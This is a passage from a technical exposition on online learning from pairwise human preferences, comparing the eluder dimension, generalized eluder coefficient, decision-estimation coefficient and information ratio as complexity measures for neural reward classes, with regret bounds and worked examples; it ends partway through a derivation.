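# Whether generalized eluder coefficients, decision-estimation coefficients and information ratios stay bounded for neural reward classes

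## Online preference learning and the failure of the eluder dimension for neural rewards

In online preference learning, a learner tries to find out what people want by showing them pairs of options and recording which one they prefer, choosing the pairs as it goes. Examples include recommender systems and the fine-tuning of language models on human feedback, where the options are candidate answers to a prompt. People find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one, but each comparison costs money and provides at most one bit of information, so theorists want to know how many comparisons a learner needs.

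Their bounds usually depend on how hard the unknown reward function is to fit to data and on a coefficient that measures how hard it is to find the data worth fitting. The oldest such coefficient is the eluder dimension, from 2013. It behaves well for linear rewards, but even for a single neuron it grows exponentially in the number of inputs. Three newer coefficients (the generalized eluder coefficient, the decision-estimation coefficient and the information ratio of posterior sampling) can be far smaller, depending on the network, the options open to the learner and the objective.

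### The preference-feedback setting

In each round $t = 1, \dots, T$, a prompt $x_t$ arrives, the learner picks two responses $a_t$ and $a_t'$, and a person marks one as better. A hidden reward function $r^\star$ assigns a number to each pair of prompt and response. The learner knows only that $r^\star$ belongs to some reward class $\mathcal{F}$, for example all the functions that a given network can compute as its weights vary. The bandit literature, where most of this theory comes from, calls prompts "contexts" and responses "arms", "actions" or "decisions". The number of available responses is $A$.

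The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

$$\Pr(a \text{ beats } a' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^\star(x,a) - r^\star(x,a')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning, and a response whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding a constant to all rewards on a prompt doesn't change them.

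Regret is the reward lost over the $T$ rounds compared with always choosing the best response. Since the learner shows two responses per round, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, charge it for the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T = \sum_{t=1}^T \Big( r^\star(x_t, a^\star_t) - \tfrac12\big[r^\star(x_t,a_t) + r^\star(x_t,a'_t)\big]\Big),$$

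where $a^\star_t$ is the best response to $x_t$. (They fix the prompt; the formula adds it back.) A laxer version charges only for the better of the two, and any bound on the average version covers that one as well. A regret bound converts directly into a number of comparisons. If regret is at most $\sqrt{CT}$, the average loss per round falls below $\varepsilon$ once $T$ exceeds $C/\varepsilon^2$.

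Comparisons are a weaker signal than rewards, in the sense that a learner can simulate one comparison from two noisy rewards. Fix a prompt and suppose the learner sees the reward of each response it plays, plus independent standard Gumbel noise. The difference between two such noise terms follows the logistic distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is $\sigma$, so the noisy reward of $a$ exceeds the noisy reward of $a'$ with exactly the Bradley–Terry probability.

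*Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020) builds a reduction on this fact. The reduction turns any preference learner into a reward learner by playing both of its chosen responses in a problem with reward feedback and giving it the comparison constructed from the two rewards. The resulting reward learner has twice the regret over twice as many rounds. Any lower bound on regret for reward learners therefore implies a bound half as large for preference learners, which is of order $\sqrt{dT}$ for linear rewards with $d$ features. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) reuses the lemma for lower bounds on finding the best response, and *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023) uses the same argument with a link that is linear in the reward gap. The reduction only requires that the original lower bound hold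 under Gumbel noise. A lower bound for noise-free rewards always does, because the learner could add the noise itself.

The sigmoid flattens out at large reward gaps, so comparing a very good response with a very bad one teaches the learner almost nothing. This loss of information is smaller than theorists long feared. The flattening is measured by $\kappa$, the largest value of $1/\sigma'$ over all pairs. If rewards lie in $[-S, S]$, $\kappa$ is about $e^{2S}$, which is more than 22,000 at $S = 5$. Older regret bounds multiply the main term by $\kappa$, but Ben Yahmed and colleagues confine it to a smaller term that, for linear classes, grows only logarithmically with $T$. Their main term depends instead on the slope at a gap of zero, which is $1/4$, because a learner that has nearly finished compares good responses with other good responses. They conclude that preference feedback is statistically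 as efficient as reward feedback. That seems right for long horizons and a modest reward range, though $\kappa$ still multiplies the smaller term. If neural rewards are hard to learn from comparisons, the main cause should therefore lie in the reward class.

### Estimation cost and exploration cost

For a finite class, $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ measures how hard it is to fit the reward function to data already collected. For an infinite class, the covering number replaces $|\mathcal{F}|$. It is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within a distance $\alpha$ of one of them. Russo and Van Roy (2013) show in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* that the logarithm of the covering number is of order $d\log(1/\alpha)$ for functions that apply a fixed Lipschitz curve to a weighted sum of $d$ features. By the same argument, the logarithm of the covering number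 for a network with bounded weights is roughly the number of weights times a logarithm, so a small network takes little data to fit.

Exploration requires extra samples because the learner has to choose which data to collect. Russo and Van Roy isolate this effect with an example in which one unknown response out of $n$ has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. If the responses are drawn at random and the task is only to predict their rewards, always predicting 0 is wrong with probability $1/n$, so there is almost nothing to learn. The VC dimension, the standard measure of complexity in supervised classification, is 1. But a learner that wants the reward has to try responses until it finds the right one. With a million responses, the estimation term $\ln n$ is about 14, while the search takes half a million attempts on average.

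A single ReLU neuron can reproduce this situation. It computes $\max\{\langle\theta,x\rangle + b,\,0\}$, where $x$ is the features of a response, and with a suitably negative bias $b$ its output is positive only on a small cap around the direction $\theta$. A sphere in $d$ dimensions contains exponentially many disjoint caps, yet only $d+1$ numbers are needed to specify each one.

### The eluder dimension

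Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension to capture exploration cost. Take a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions on a set of points and a scale $\varepsilon > 0$. A point $z$ is *$\varepsilon$-independent* of earlier points $z_1,\dots,z_n$ if the class contains two functions $f$ and $g$ with

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(z_i)-g(z_i)\big)^2} \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(z) - g(z) > \varepsilon .$$

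A point $z$ is $\varepsilon$-independent of the points seen so far if two functions in $\mathcal{F}$ can nearly agree on those points and still disagree at $z$. The eluder dimension $\dim_E(\mathcal{F},\varepsilon)$ is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some $\varepsilon' \ge \varepsilon$, every point is $\varepsilon'$-independent of its predecessors. The name refers to an imagined opponent who keeps showing the learner points it does not yet understand. With reward feedback, the points are responses or prompt-response pairs, while with preference feedback they are pairs of responses and the functions are reward differences.

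A case with one prompt and three responses is small enough to do by hand. Suppose that the person likes at most one of the three:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $f_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $f_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $f_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Set $\varepsilon = 1/2$. Response 1 is independent of the empty list, because $f_1$ and $f_0$ differ there by 1. Response 2 is independent of response 1, because $f_2$ and $f_0$ agree on response 1 and differ on response 2. Response 3 is independent of both, by the same argument with $f_3$ and $f_0$. A fourth entry would have to repeat a response, and functions that agree on a response to within $1/2$ cannot differ there by more. The eluder dimension is 3, as large as the response set. (Without $f_0$ it would be 2, since two zeros would then give away the answer. Russo and Van Roy put the dimension of their $n$-response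 example at $n$ where the strict count is $n-1$, which makes no difference to the point.)

By contrast, the class in which the three rewards are $\theta$, $-\theta$ and 0, for some unknown $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1, has infinitely many members but an eluder dimension of 1, because two functions that differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on response 1 differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on all three. The eluder dimension depends on how far knowledge of one response carries over to the others, and depends little on the number of functions.

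The regret bound comes from an algorithm based on optimism, meaning that the learner plays the response that looks best under the most favourable reward function still consistent with the data. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give the argument for reward feedback in a form that takes three steps:

1. The learner keeps a confidence set of all functions whose squared distance from the best fit, summed over past rounds, is at most $\beta^2$, with $\beta^2$ of order $\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)$. With probability $1-\delta$ the true function never leaves this set.
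2. The favourable function promises at least as much as the best response really delivers. The regret in a round is therefore at most the gap, at the response played, between the promise and the truth.
3. Such a gap can exceed a level $\alpha$ in at most about $(\beta^2/\alpha^2)\cdot\dim_E(\mathcal{F},\alpha)$ rounds, since each large gap needs a response that the earlier data left undetermined. Sorted by size, the $k$-th largest gap is then at most of order $\beta\sqrt{\dim_E/k}$, and summing over $k$ gives the total.

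The result, for rewards in $[0,1]$ and up to constants, is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T \lesssim \sqrt{\dim_E(\mathcal{F},T^{-1/2})\cdot T\cdot \log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)} .$$

The regret bound multiplies an exploration term by an estimation term under the square root, and it does not depend on the number of responses. Russo and Van Roy prove a bound of the same order, up to logarithmic factors, on regret averaged over the prior for posterior sampling, which draws a reward function from the current posterior and plays the best response under it. Ben Yahmed and colleagues' bound for comparisons has the same form, with an eluder dimension adapted to the sigmoid.

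For linear rewards in $d$ dimensions, the eluder dimension is of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is nearly ideal. If the reward is a fixed increasing function of a linear score, with slope between $\mu$ and $L$, the known bound grows by a factor of $L^2/\mu^2$. The eluder dimension can also be small outside this family. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) shows that the parity functions on $d$ bits have eluder dimension at most $d$, although writing them as monotone transforms of linear functions requires at least about $2^{d/2}$ dimensions.

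The ReLU function has slope zero on half the line, so $\mu = 0$ and the factor $L^2/\mu^2$ is infinite. The problem lies in the eluder dimension itself as well as in the proof. Foster and Rakhlin report that for one ReLU neuron, with either a plus or a minus sign in front, the eluder dimension at constant $\varepsilon$ is at least of order $e^d$. For a neuron with a bias term and weights of norm at most $R$, Li and colleagues give the explicit lower bound $(R/4\varepsilon)^{d/2}$. With $d = 20$, $R = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the neuron has 21 parameters and an eluder dimension of at least $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million. The regret bound would then guarantee an average loss of about 0.05 only after some four billion rounds, ignoring constants and the logarithm, and the representations inside a language model have far more than 20 dimensions. The eluder dimension is just as large for comparisons,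 because the functions Li and colleagues use to prove their bound are all zero at the origin, so pairing every response with the origin produces an equally long sequence for reward differences.

Analyses of preference learning still use the eluder dimension. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) states its regret bounds for learning from human feedback in terms of an eluder dimension over pairs of responses. *OPRIDE* (2026), on preference-based reinforcement learning, assumes that the eluder dimension of the differences in return is finite. These theorems are correct as stated, but they may give only very weak guarantees for a reward model with ReLU units.

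### Why the eluder dimension can be too pessimistic

The definition allows any sequence of points. Li and colleagues describe the points as "adversarially chosen", and they need not be responses that a reward-seeking learner would ever play. The original definition also allows any pair of functions that nearly agree on the earlier points, even if neither agrees with the rewards the learner observed. Li and colleagues instead fix one function of the pair as the truth, which cannot increase the dimension. Their exponential bound for the ReLU neuron still holds under this restriction, so in that case the exponential growth must come from the free choice of points.

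The eluder dimension can be large even for logistic models, which learners handle well in practice. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, prove that a version of the eluder dimension for general losses can grow exponentially in the norm of the parameters when the model is a sigmoid of a linear score. The constant in their exponent is $1/4300$, so the result shows a trend but is little guide to models of realistic size. Their remedy, which is more useful, is to restrict the dimension to a small neighbourhood of the true function. This reduces it to order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ but adds regret while the learner is still finding that neighbourhood. Ben Yahmed and colleagues object that in general nothing controls this early regret, and they put the slope of the sigmoid into the definition instead.

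Slack can also come from the algorithm, because a coefficient that describes only how optimism behaves will overstate the difficulty of some problems. Foster and Rakhlin describe a problem with $A$ ordinary responses, one of which is best, and $\log_2 A$ additional "cheating" responses. The cheating responses never have reward above 0, but their rewards encode the index of the best ordinary response in binary. With $A = 1024$, a learner that tries each of the ten cheating responses a few times can identify the best response and stop incurring regret. An optimistic learner never tries them, because they are not optimal under any reward function in the class, and it searches the 1024 ordinary responses with regret of order $\sqrt{AT}$. Posterior sampling ignores them for the same reason.

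Changing the objective can also help. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, study a learner that is penalized for departing from a reference model, as is usual in language-model training, and their regret bound does not contain the eluder dimension. For the ReLU neuron, Foster and Rakhlin call the eluder dimension "overly pessimistic" and note that a different algorithm can do better. However, a neuron that rewards one small region is still hard for every algorithm.

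### What "bounded" means

Li and colleagues observe that the eluder dimension on a finite domain cannot exceed the number of points, because a repeated point adds nothing to the sequence. When prompts vary, the points are prompt-response pairs, so this bound can be enormous even if each prompt has only two candidate responses. The newer coefficients are also finite when the response set is finite. With $A$ responses, the decision-estimation coefficient is at most of order $A/\gamma$, where the parameter $\gamma$ sets the weight of information relative to regret.

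Finiteness is thus a very weak property here. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about $10^{470}$ different responses of 100 tokens, and a guarantee proportional to that number is useless. A coefficient counts as bounded if it grows at most polynomially in the dimension $d$ and the inverse accuracy $1/\varepsilon$, and does not grow with the number of responses unless that dependence is stated. The decision-estimation coefficient must be at most such a quantity divided by $\gamma$. By this standard, the eluder dimension is bounded for linear rewards but not for a single ReLU neuron with a bias term.

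## Three newer coefficients and how they are related

The eluder dimension allows any sequence of responses, including ones that no reward-seeking learner would play, and its regret bound is for optimistic exploration. Each newer coefficient drops one or both of these features. The generalized eluder coefficient (GEC) covers only responses that score well under the learner's own hypotheses. The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) allows the learner to explore in whatever way suits the class. The information ratio compares the reward that a strategy loses in a round with how much the learner learns about the best response.

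### The generalized eluder coefficient

Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *GEC*, define their coefficient for problems in which each round has $H$ steps, like the moves of a game. Choosing a single response is the case $H = 1$. A hypothesis $f$ is a candidate description of the problem, for example a reward function. Its policy $\pi_f$ is the one that would be best if $f$ were true, $V_f$ is the value that $f$ predicts for this policy, and $V^{\pi_f}$ is the value that the policy really has. Each hypothesis also comes with an exploration policy for every step, which the learner follows to collect data. A discrepancy function scores how badly a hypothesis fits such data, and $\mathrm{err}_h(s,t)$ is the expected score of the hypothesis from round $t$ on the data for step $h$ from round $s$. The GEC is the smallest $d \ge 0$ such that every sequence of hypotheses $f^1,\dots,f^T$ satisfies

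$$\sum_{t=1}^T \big(V_{f^t} - V^{\pi_{f^t}}\big) \le \Big[ d \sum_{h=1}^H \sum_{t=1}^T \sum_{s<t} \mathrm{err}_h(s,t) \Big]^{1/2} + 2\sqrt{dHT} + \epsilon HT .$$

With one prompt, one step per round, squared error as the discrepancy and greedy data collection, the inequality is easier to read. Write $a_t$ for the best response under $f^t$. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \big(f^t(a_t) - r^\star(a_t)\big) \le \Big[ d \sum_{t=1}^T \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} \big(f^t(a_s) - r^\star(a_s)\big)^2 \Big]^{1/2} + 2\sqrt{dT} + \epsilon T .$$

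The left side adds up how much each hypothesis overestimates the reward of the response it scores highest, and the right side adds up how badly the same hypotheses fit the data from earlier rounds. A small $d$ means that a hypothesis that fits the earlier data cannot greatly overestimate that reward, at least on average over a long run.

The errors on the left keep their signs. A hypothesis that predicts 0.9 for a response worth 0.6 contributes $+0.3$, and if the next predicts 0.5 for the same response, it contributes $-0.1$. Errors on any other response do not appear on the left, however large. The eluder dimension, by contrast, counts overestimates and underestimates alike, on any response. A class whose functions disagree mainly about poor responses can therefore have a small GEC and a large eluder dimension.

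In the first round there are no earlier data, so the sum in brackets is empty. Without the term $2\sqrt{dHT}$, no finite $d$ could then cover a first hypothesis that is too optimistic. The term $\epsilon HT$ allows an error of $\epsilon$ per step, much as the scale $\varepsilon$ does in the eluder dimension. Zhong and colleagues call these two terms together the burn-in cost. They suggest $\epsilon = 1/(HT)$, which makes the second term equal to 1.

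For an optimistic learner, the regret bound follows much as it does for the eluder dimension. Each round's regret is at most the overestimate on the left of the inequality, and the confidence set keeps each hypothesis's total squared error on past data below some $\beta$ that grows only logarithmically with $T$. For one-step problems, the sum in brackets is therefore at most $\beta T$, so regret is at most of order $\sqrt{d\beta T}$, plus the burn-in term.

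Ordinary posterior sampling does not guarantee optimism, since a hypothesis drawn at random may predict less than the best achievable value. Zhong and colleagues repair this by tilting the prior towards hypotheses that predict high values. For a finite hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$ they obtain regret of order

$$\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{GEC}}\cdot H T \cdot \log|\mathcal{H}|},$$

and this bound holds for every true hypothesis in the class instead of on average over a prior. It has the same shape as the eluder bound, with the GEC in the place of the eluder dimension.

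The GEC depends on the discrepancy function and the exploration policies as well as the class. Zhong and colleagues count only the loss of the policy $\pi_{f^t}$ that the learner recommends in a round, even if it follows another policy to collect data. If people see the exploratory responses, the total loss also includes the loss on those responses.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, start from the learner's choice of what to play. They describe the unknown problem by a model $M$, which gives for each response $a$ the distribution $M(a)$ of what the learner observes after playing it. The mean reward of $a$ under $M$ is $f^M(a)$, and $a_M$ is the response with the highest mean reward. For a class of models $\mathcal{M}$, a reference model $\overline{M}$ and a parameter $\gamma > 0$,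 the DEC is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal{M},\overline{M}) = \inf_{p}\, \sup_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\, \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\Big[ f^M(a_M) - f^M(a) - \gamma\, D_H^2\big(M(a),\overline{M}(a)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p$ ranges over probability distributions on responses, and $D_H^2(P,Q) = \int(\sqrt{dP}-\sqrt{dQ})^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no overlap. The DEC of the class, $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal{M})$, is the largest value over reference models in $\mathcal{M}$.

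The formula gives the value of a one-round game in which the reference model is the learner's current guess. The learner commits to a distribution $p$ over responses, and an opponent who knows $p$ then picks the true model to make regret large. But the opponent's score is reduced by $\gamma$ for each unit by which the true model's observations differ from what the guess predicts. If the coefficient is small, the learner can always choose $p$ so that it either loses little in the round or sees evidence that the guess is wrong. Raising $\gamma$ gives that evidence more weight, so the value of the game falls.

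Foster and Rakhlin use a simpler version for reward feedback, with the squared difference in mean reward in place of the Hellinger distance. It is at least as large as the Hellinger version when rewards lie in $[0,1]$. For $A$ responses with unrestricted rewards they solve the game exactly. Its value is $(A-1)/(4\gamma)$, and the best strategy is inverse gap weighting,

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{\lambda + 4\gamma\big(\max_b \hat f(b) - \hat f(a)\big)},$$

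where $\hat f$ is the guess and the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that the learner estimates the rewards of three responses as 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 and sets $\gamma = 50$. It then plays them with probabilities of about 94%, 5% and 1%, and the value of the game is $2/200 = 0.01$. The worse a response looks, the less often the learner tries it, but the probability never reaches zero.

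The Hellinger distance matters when observations carry information beyond their mean. Foster and colleagues give an example in which the far decimal places of the reward reveal which response is best, but only when the learner plays that response. The mean rewards are almost the same as in an ordinary bandit problem, where regret is of order $\sqrt{AT}$, but here the learner can find the best response by trying each one once, so regret is at most of order $A$. A squared difference of means would not capture the information in those decimal places. Comparisons cannot carry extra information in this way because they have only two outcomes.

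Estimation-to-Decisions is the algorithm that turns the coefficient into a regret bound. In round $t$ the learner

1. fits a model $\widehat{M}_t$ to all data so far, by any method of online estimation;
2. solves the game with $\widehat{M}_t$ as the reference model, which gives a distribution $p_t$;
3. draws $a_t$ from $p_t$, plays it and adds the observation to the data.

Let $M^\star$ be the true model and let $\mathrm{Est}$ be the total estimation error, $\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p_t} D_H^2(M^\star(a),\widehat{M}_t(a))$. Foster and colleagues need only to subtract this error and add it back:

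$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Reg}_T &= \sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p_t}\Big[f^{M^\star}(a_{M^\star}) - f^{M^\star}(a) - \gamma D_H^2\big(M^\star(a),\widehat{M}_t(a)\big)\Big] + \gamma\,\mathrm{Est}\\
&\le \sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal{M},\widehat{M}_t) + \gamma\,\mathrm{Est}\\
&\le T\,\sup_{\overline{M}}\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal{M},\overline{M}) + \gamma\,\mathrm{Est}.
\end{aligned}$$

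The middle line holds because $M^\star$ is one of the models the opponent can choose, and the learner chooses $p_t$ to minimize the worst case over all of them. The proof does not require a confidence set or optimism.

For a finite class, Vovk's aggregating algorithm keeps the expected estimation error at or below $\log|\mathcal{M}|$. Its estimates are weighted mixtures of models, so the supremum in the last line has to include mixtures as reference models. If the coefficient is then at most $C/\gamma$, choosing $\gamma = \sqrt{CT/\log|\mathcal{M}|}$ gives expected regret of at most $2\sqrt{CT\log|\mathcal{M}|}$. Here $C$ reflects the difficulty of exploration and $\log|\mathcal{M}|$ the difficulty of estimation. For the DEC, "bounded" therefore has to mean at most a polynomial quantity divided by $\gamma$.

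The argument also holds for preference feedback if a decision is a pair of responses and the observation is the person's choice, because no step uses an observed reward. However, Foster and colleagues show that passing observations through a channel, which may discard information, never lowers the coefficient. A comparison keeps only the sign of the difference between two noisy rewards, so observing it instead of the rewards can only raise the coefficient or leave it unchanged.

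Zhong and colleagues object that Estimation-to-Decisions requires a complicated minimax optimization to solve the game in every round, and they consider posterior sampling easier to implement. For small response sets, inverse gap weighting avoids this optimization, and any distribution that certifies an upper bound on the game's value can replace the exact solution. For a large network with a vast response set, a small DEC may imply that few comparisons suffice without providing a practical way to choose them.

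### A lower bound on regret for every algorithm

The DEC also limits what any learner can achieve. Foster and colleagues prove that, for every class of models and every algorithm, some model in the class causes regret of at least order

$$\max_{\gamma}\ \min\big\{\mathrm{dec}^{\mathrm{loc}}_\gamma(\mathcal{M})\cdot T,\ \gamma\big\},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The superscript stands for localization. The opponent may choose only models whose best reward exceeds that of the reference model by at most a radius of about $\gamma/T$. Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable, because there are classes for which the unrestricted coefficient is larger than the regret that a good algorithm achieves. The constants in the proof are huge (one of them is $2^{15}$), so the theorem is useful for growth rates and says little about the regret over a particular number of rounds.

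The proof turns the game against the learner. Fix an algorithm, run it on the reference model $\overline{M}$, and record how often it plays each response on average. These frequencies form a distribution $p$. By the definition of the coefficient, some alternative model $M$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[f^M(a_M) - f^M(a)\big] \ge \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[D_H^2(M(a),\overline{M}(a))\big] + \mathrm{dec}^{\mathrm{loc}}_\gamma .$$

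So $p$ would perform poorly if $M$ were true. The algorithm could do better on $M$ only by detecting that the model is not $\overline{M}$ and changing its behaviour. The Hellinger term limits how far its behaviour can change, and localization makes that limit tight enough for the argument to hold. The algorithm therefore still loses about $\mathrm{dec}^{\mathrm{loc}}_\gamma$ per round.

To show that a coefficient is large, it is often enough to find $N$ models with little in common. Suppose that each response earns a good reward in at most one of them, and that only the same response distinguishes that model from the reference. If other responses lose $\Delta$ and the informative one has a squared Hellinger distance of at most $3\Delta^2$, as for coin flips with a success rate of $1/2$ or $1/2+\Delta$, then Foster and colleagues obtain

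$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma \ge \frac{\Delta}{2} - \frac{3\gamma\Delta^2}{N}.$$

Setting $\Delta = N/(12\gamma)$ gives a lower bound of $N/(48\gamma)$ for large enough $\gamma$. For $N = A$ separate responses, this bound is within a factor of about 12 of the exact value for the squared-error game. A reward class that contains exponentially many such models has an exponential DEC, and this limit applies to every algorithm.

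Foster and colleagues also derive a test of whether learning is possible. If the estimation error grows more slowly than $T^q$ for some $q < 1$, then, under technical conditions, an algorithm with regret below $T^p$ for some $p < 1$ exists exactly when the DEC shrinks at least as fast as some power of $1/\gamma$. The test is coarse because it does not distinguish a dimension of 10 from a dimension of $10^{10}$.

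The upper and lower bounds differ in their estimation term, which is $\gamma\log|\mathcal{M}|$ in the upper bound and only $\gamma$ in the lower bound. Neither bound is tight in every case. For $A$ unrelated responses, a refined upper bound gives $\sqrt{AT\log A}$ and the lower bound gives $\sqrt{AT}$, which is the true rate. For linear rewards on the unit ball in $d$ dimensions, the lower bound is $\sqrt{dT}$ and the upper bound gives the correct rate, $d\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms. With $d = 100$, the lower bound is too small by a factor of 10. Foster and colleagues conclude that no complete answer is possible without further complexity parameters. The gap matters less for separating polynomial from exponential difficulty, because the estimation term is polynomial for a network of polynomial size.

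The refined upper bound replaces $\log|\mathcal{M}|$ with the logarithm of the number of responses that could be best, because a learner can choose well without knowing the whole model. However, the coefficient must then cover every mixture of models in the class, and the original proof shows that a suitable algorithm exists without constructing one. A mixture can behave unlike any single network, so the refined bound is not always better for neural rewards.

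In 2023 Foster and co-authors tightened the lower bound with a constrained version of the coefficient. It replaces the penalty on information with a fixed budget:

$$\mathrm{dec}^{\mathrm{c}}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{M},\overline{M}) = \inf_p\ \sup_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[f^M(a_M)-f^M(a)\big]\ :\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[D_H^2(M(a),\overline{M}(a))\big]\le\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

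The opponent may now choose any model that the learner's own play would barely distinguish from the guess. With a limit of about $1/T$ on the evidence per round, the total after $T$ rounds is of order 1, too little to tell the two models apart with confidence. Regret is therefore at least of order $T$ times the constrained coefficient, up to logarithms. The upper bound has the same form but with a limit of about $\log|\mathcal{M}|/T$, so the gap between the two bounds again comes from the error in estimating the model.

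For example, in the $A$-response problem, whatever $p$ the learner chooses, it plays some response with probability at most $1/A$. The opponent makes that response better than the rest by $\Delta$. This produces at most $3\Delta^2/A$ in evidence, which is within the limit when $\Delta = \sqrt{A/(3T)}$. Over $T$ rounds the learner loses about $\Delta T$, or $\sqrt{AT/3}$, which is the right order. This version needs no localization and directly bounds expected regret. Foster and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, it is equivalent to the localized DEC.

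### The information ratio

Russo and Van Roy developed the information ratio after their work on the eluder dimension, as a tool for learners that start from a prior. The prior makes the best response $a^\star$ a random variable, and each observation tells the learner something about it. In round $t$, the information ratio of a strategy is

$$\Gamma_t = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_t[\,r^\star(a^\star) - r^\star(a_t)\,]\big)^2}{I_t\big(a^\star;(a_t,y_t)\big)},$$

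where $y_t$ is the observation, $\mathbb{E}_t$ averages over everything still uncertain given the data so far, and $I_t$ is the mutual information. The mutual information is the amount by which the learner expects the entropy of $a^\star$ to fall when it sees $y_t$. A ratio of 10 means that a learner which loses 0.1 in expectation learns $0.1^2/10 = 0.001$ nats about the best response (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

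A bound on the ratio limits regret because there is only so much to learn. If $\Gamma_t \le \Gamma$ in every round, the expected regret in round $t$ is at most the square root of $\Gamma$ times the expected information gain. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the sum over rounds by $\sqrt{\Gamma T}$ times the square root of the total information. The total cannot exceed the entropy $H(a^\star)$ that the learner starts with, so

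$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Reg}_T] \le \sqrt{\Gamma\, H(a^\star)\, T}.$$

In this bound, the entropy of the best response measures how hard estimation is, and $\Gamma$ measures how hard exploration is. The entropy is at most $\log A$, which stays manageable even for language. There are roughly $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, and the logarithm of that number is about 1,080. When prompts vary, $a^\star$ must be a rule that gives the best response to every prompt. Its entropy can be as large as $\log|\mathcal{F}|$, which is still moderate for a small network. When the bound is too large to be useful for a neural reward class, the reason is usually that the ratio $\Gamma$ is large.

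For posterior sampling, the ratio is at most $A/2$ when observed rewards lie in $[0,1]$. The proof rests on the fact that the sampled response $a_t$ and the best response $a^\star$ have the same distribution given the data. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that $a$ is best. The expected regret is then

$$\sum_a p(a)\Big(\mathbb{E}_t[r^\star(a)\mid a^\star = a] - \mathbb{E}_t[r^\star(a)]\Big).$$

Each bracket measures how much the learner would revise its estimate of $a$ if it learned that $a$ is best. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the sum is at most $\sqrt{A}$ times the square root of $\sum_a p(a)^2(\cdots)^2$, whose terms are among those that make up the information gain. The factor of $1/2$ comes from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds a squared difference of means by half a divergence. The factor $A$ is a worst case for responses that reveal nothing about each other, and structure in the rewards can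 make the ratio far smaller.

Regret here is averaged over the prior, so it may be higher for a particular reward function. The information ratio depends on the strategy as well as the reward class. Russo and Van Roy's information-directed sampling chooses the distribution over responses with the smallest ratio in each round, so its ratio can be much smaller than that of posterior sampling on the same problem.

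### Which coefficient bounds which

The information ratio leads to the DEC through a change in who knows what. In the DEC game the learner moves before the opponent chooses a model. In the Bayesian dual, the opponent first announces a prior $\mu$ over models, and the learner then picks its distribution:

$$\underline{\mathrm{dec}}_\gamma(\mathcal{M},\overline{M}) = \sup_{\mu}\,\inf_p\,\mathbb{E}_{M\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\Big[f^M(a_M)-f^M(a)-\gamma D_H^2\big(M(a),\overline{M}(a)\big)\Big].$$

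Knowing the prior can only help the learner, so the dual is never larger than the DEC. Foster and colleagues prove that the two are equal when the response set is finite and rewards are bounded, and they expect equality to hold under weaker conditions.

The learner in the dual game may use posterior sampling, with $\mu$ as the posterior. Whatever value this achieves is an upper bound on the dual, and hence on the DEC. A bound on the information ratio gives such a value almost at once, because

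$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{\Gamma\cdot\text{information}} \le \frac{\Gamma}{4\gamma} + \gamma\cdot\text{information}.$$

This is the DEC's trade-off with mutual information as the measure of evidence. Mutual information can exceed the Hellinger term, so the step needs care in general, but it holds directly in the squared-error version because the variance of the rewards under the prior is the least evidence that any reference model can yield. For $A$ responses, the argument gives the bound $A/(4\gamma)$, which is almost exactly the value of the game. There is no reverse inequality, because the dual uses the learner's best distribution and posterior sampling is only one candidate.

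The same route connects the DEC to the eluder dimension. Foster and colleagues show that, for rewards in $[0,1]$ and $\gamma \ge e$,

$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma \le C\,\inf_{\Delta>0}\Big\{\Delta + \frac{\log^2\gamma}{\gamma}\,\dim_E(\mathcal{F},\Delta)\Big\}$$

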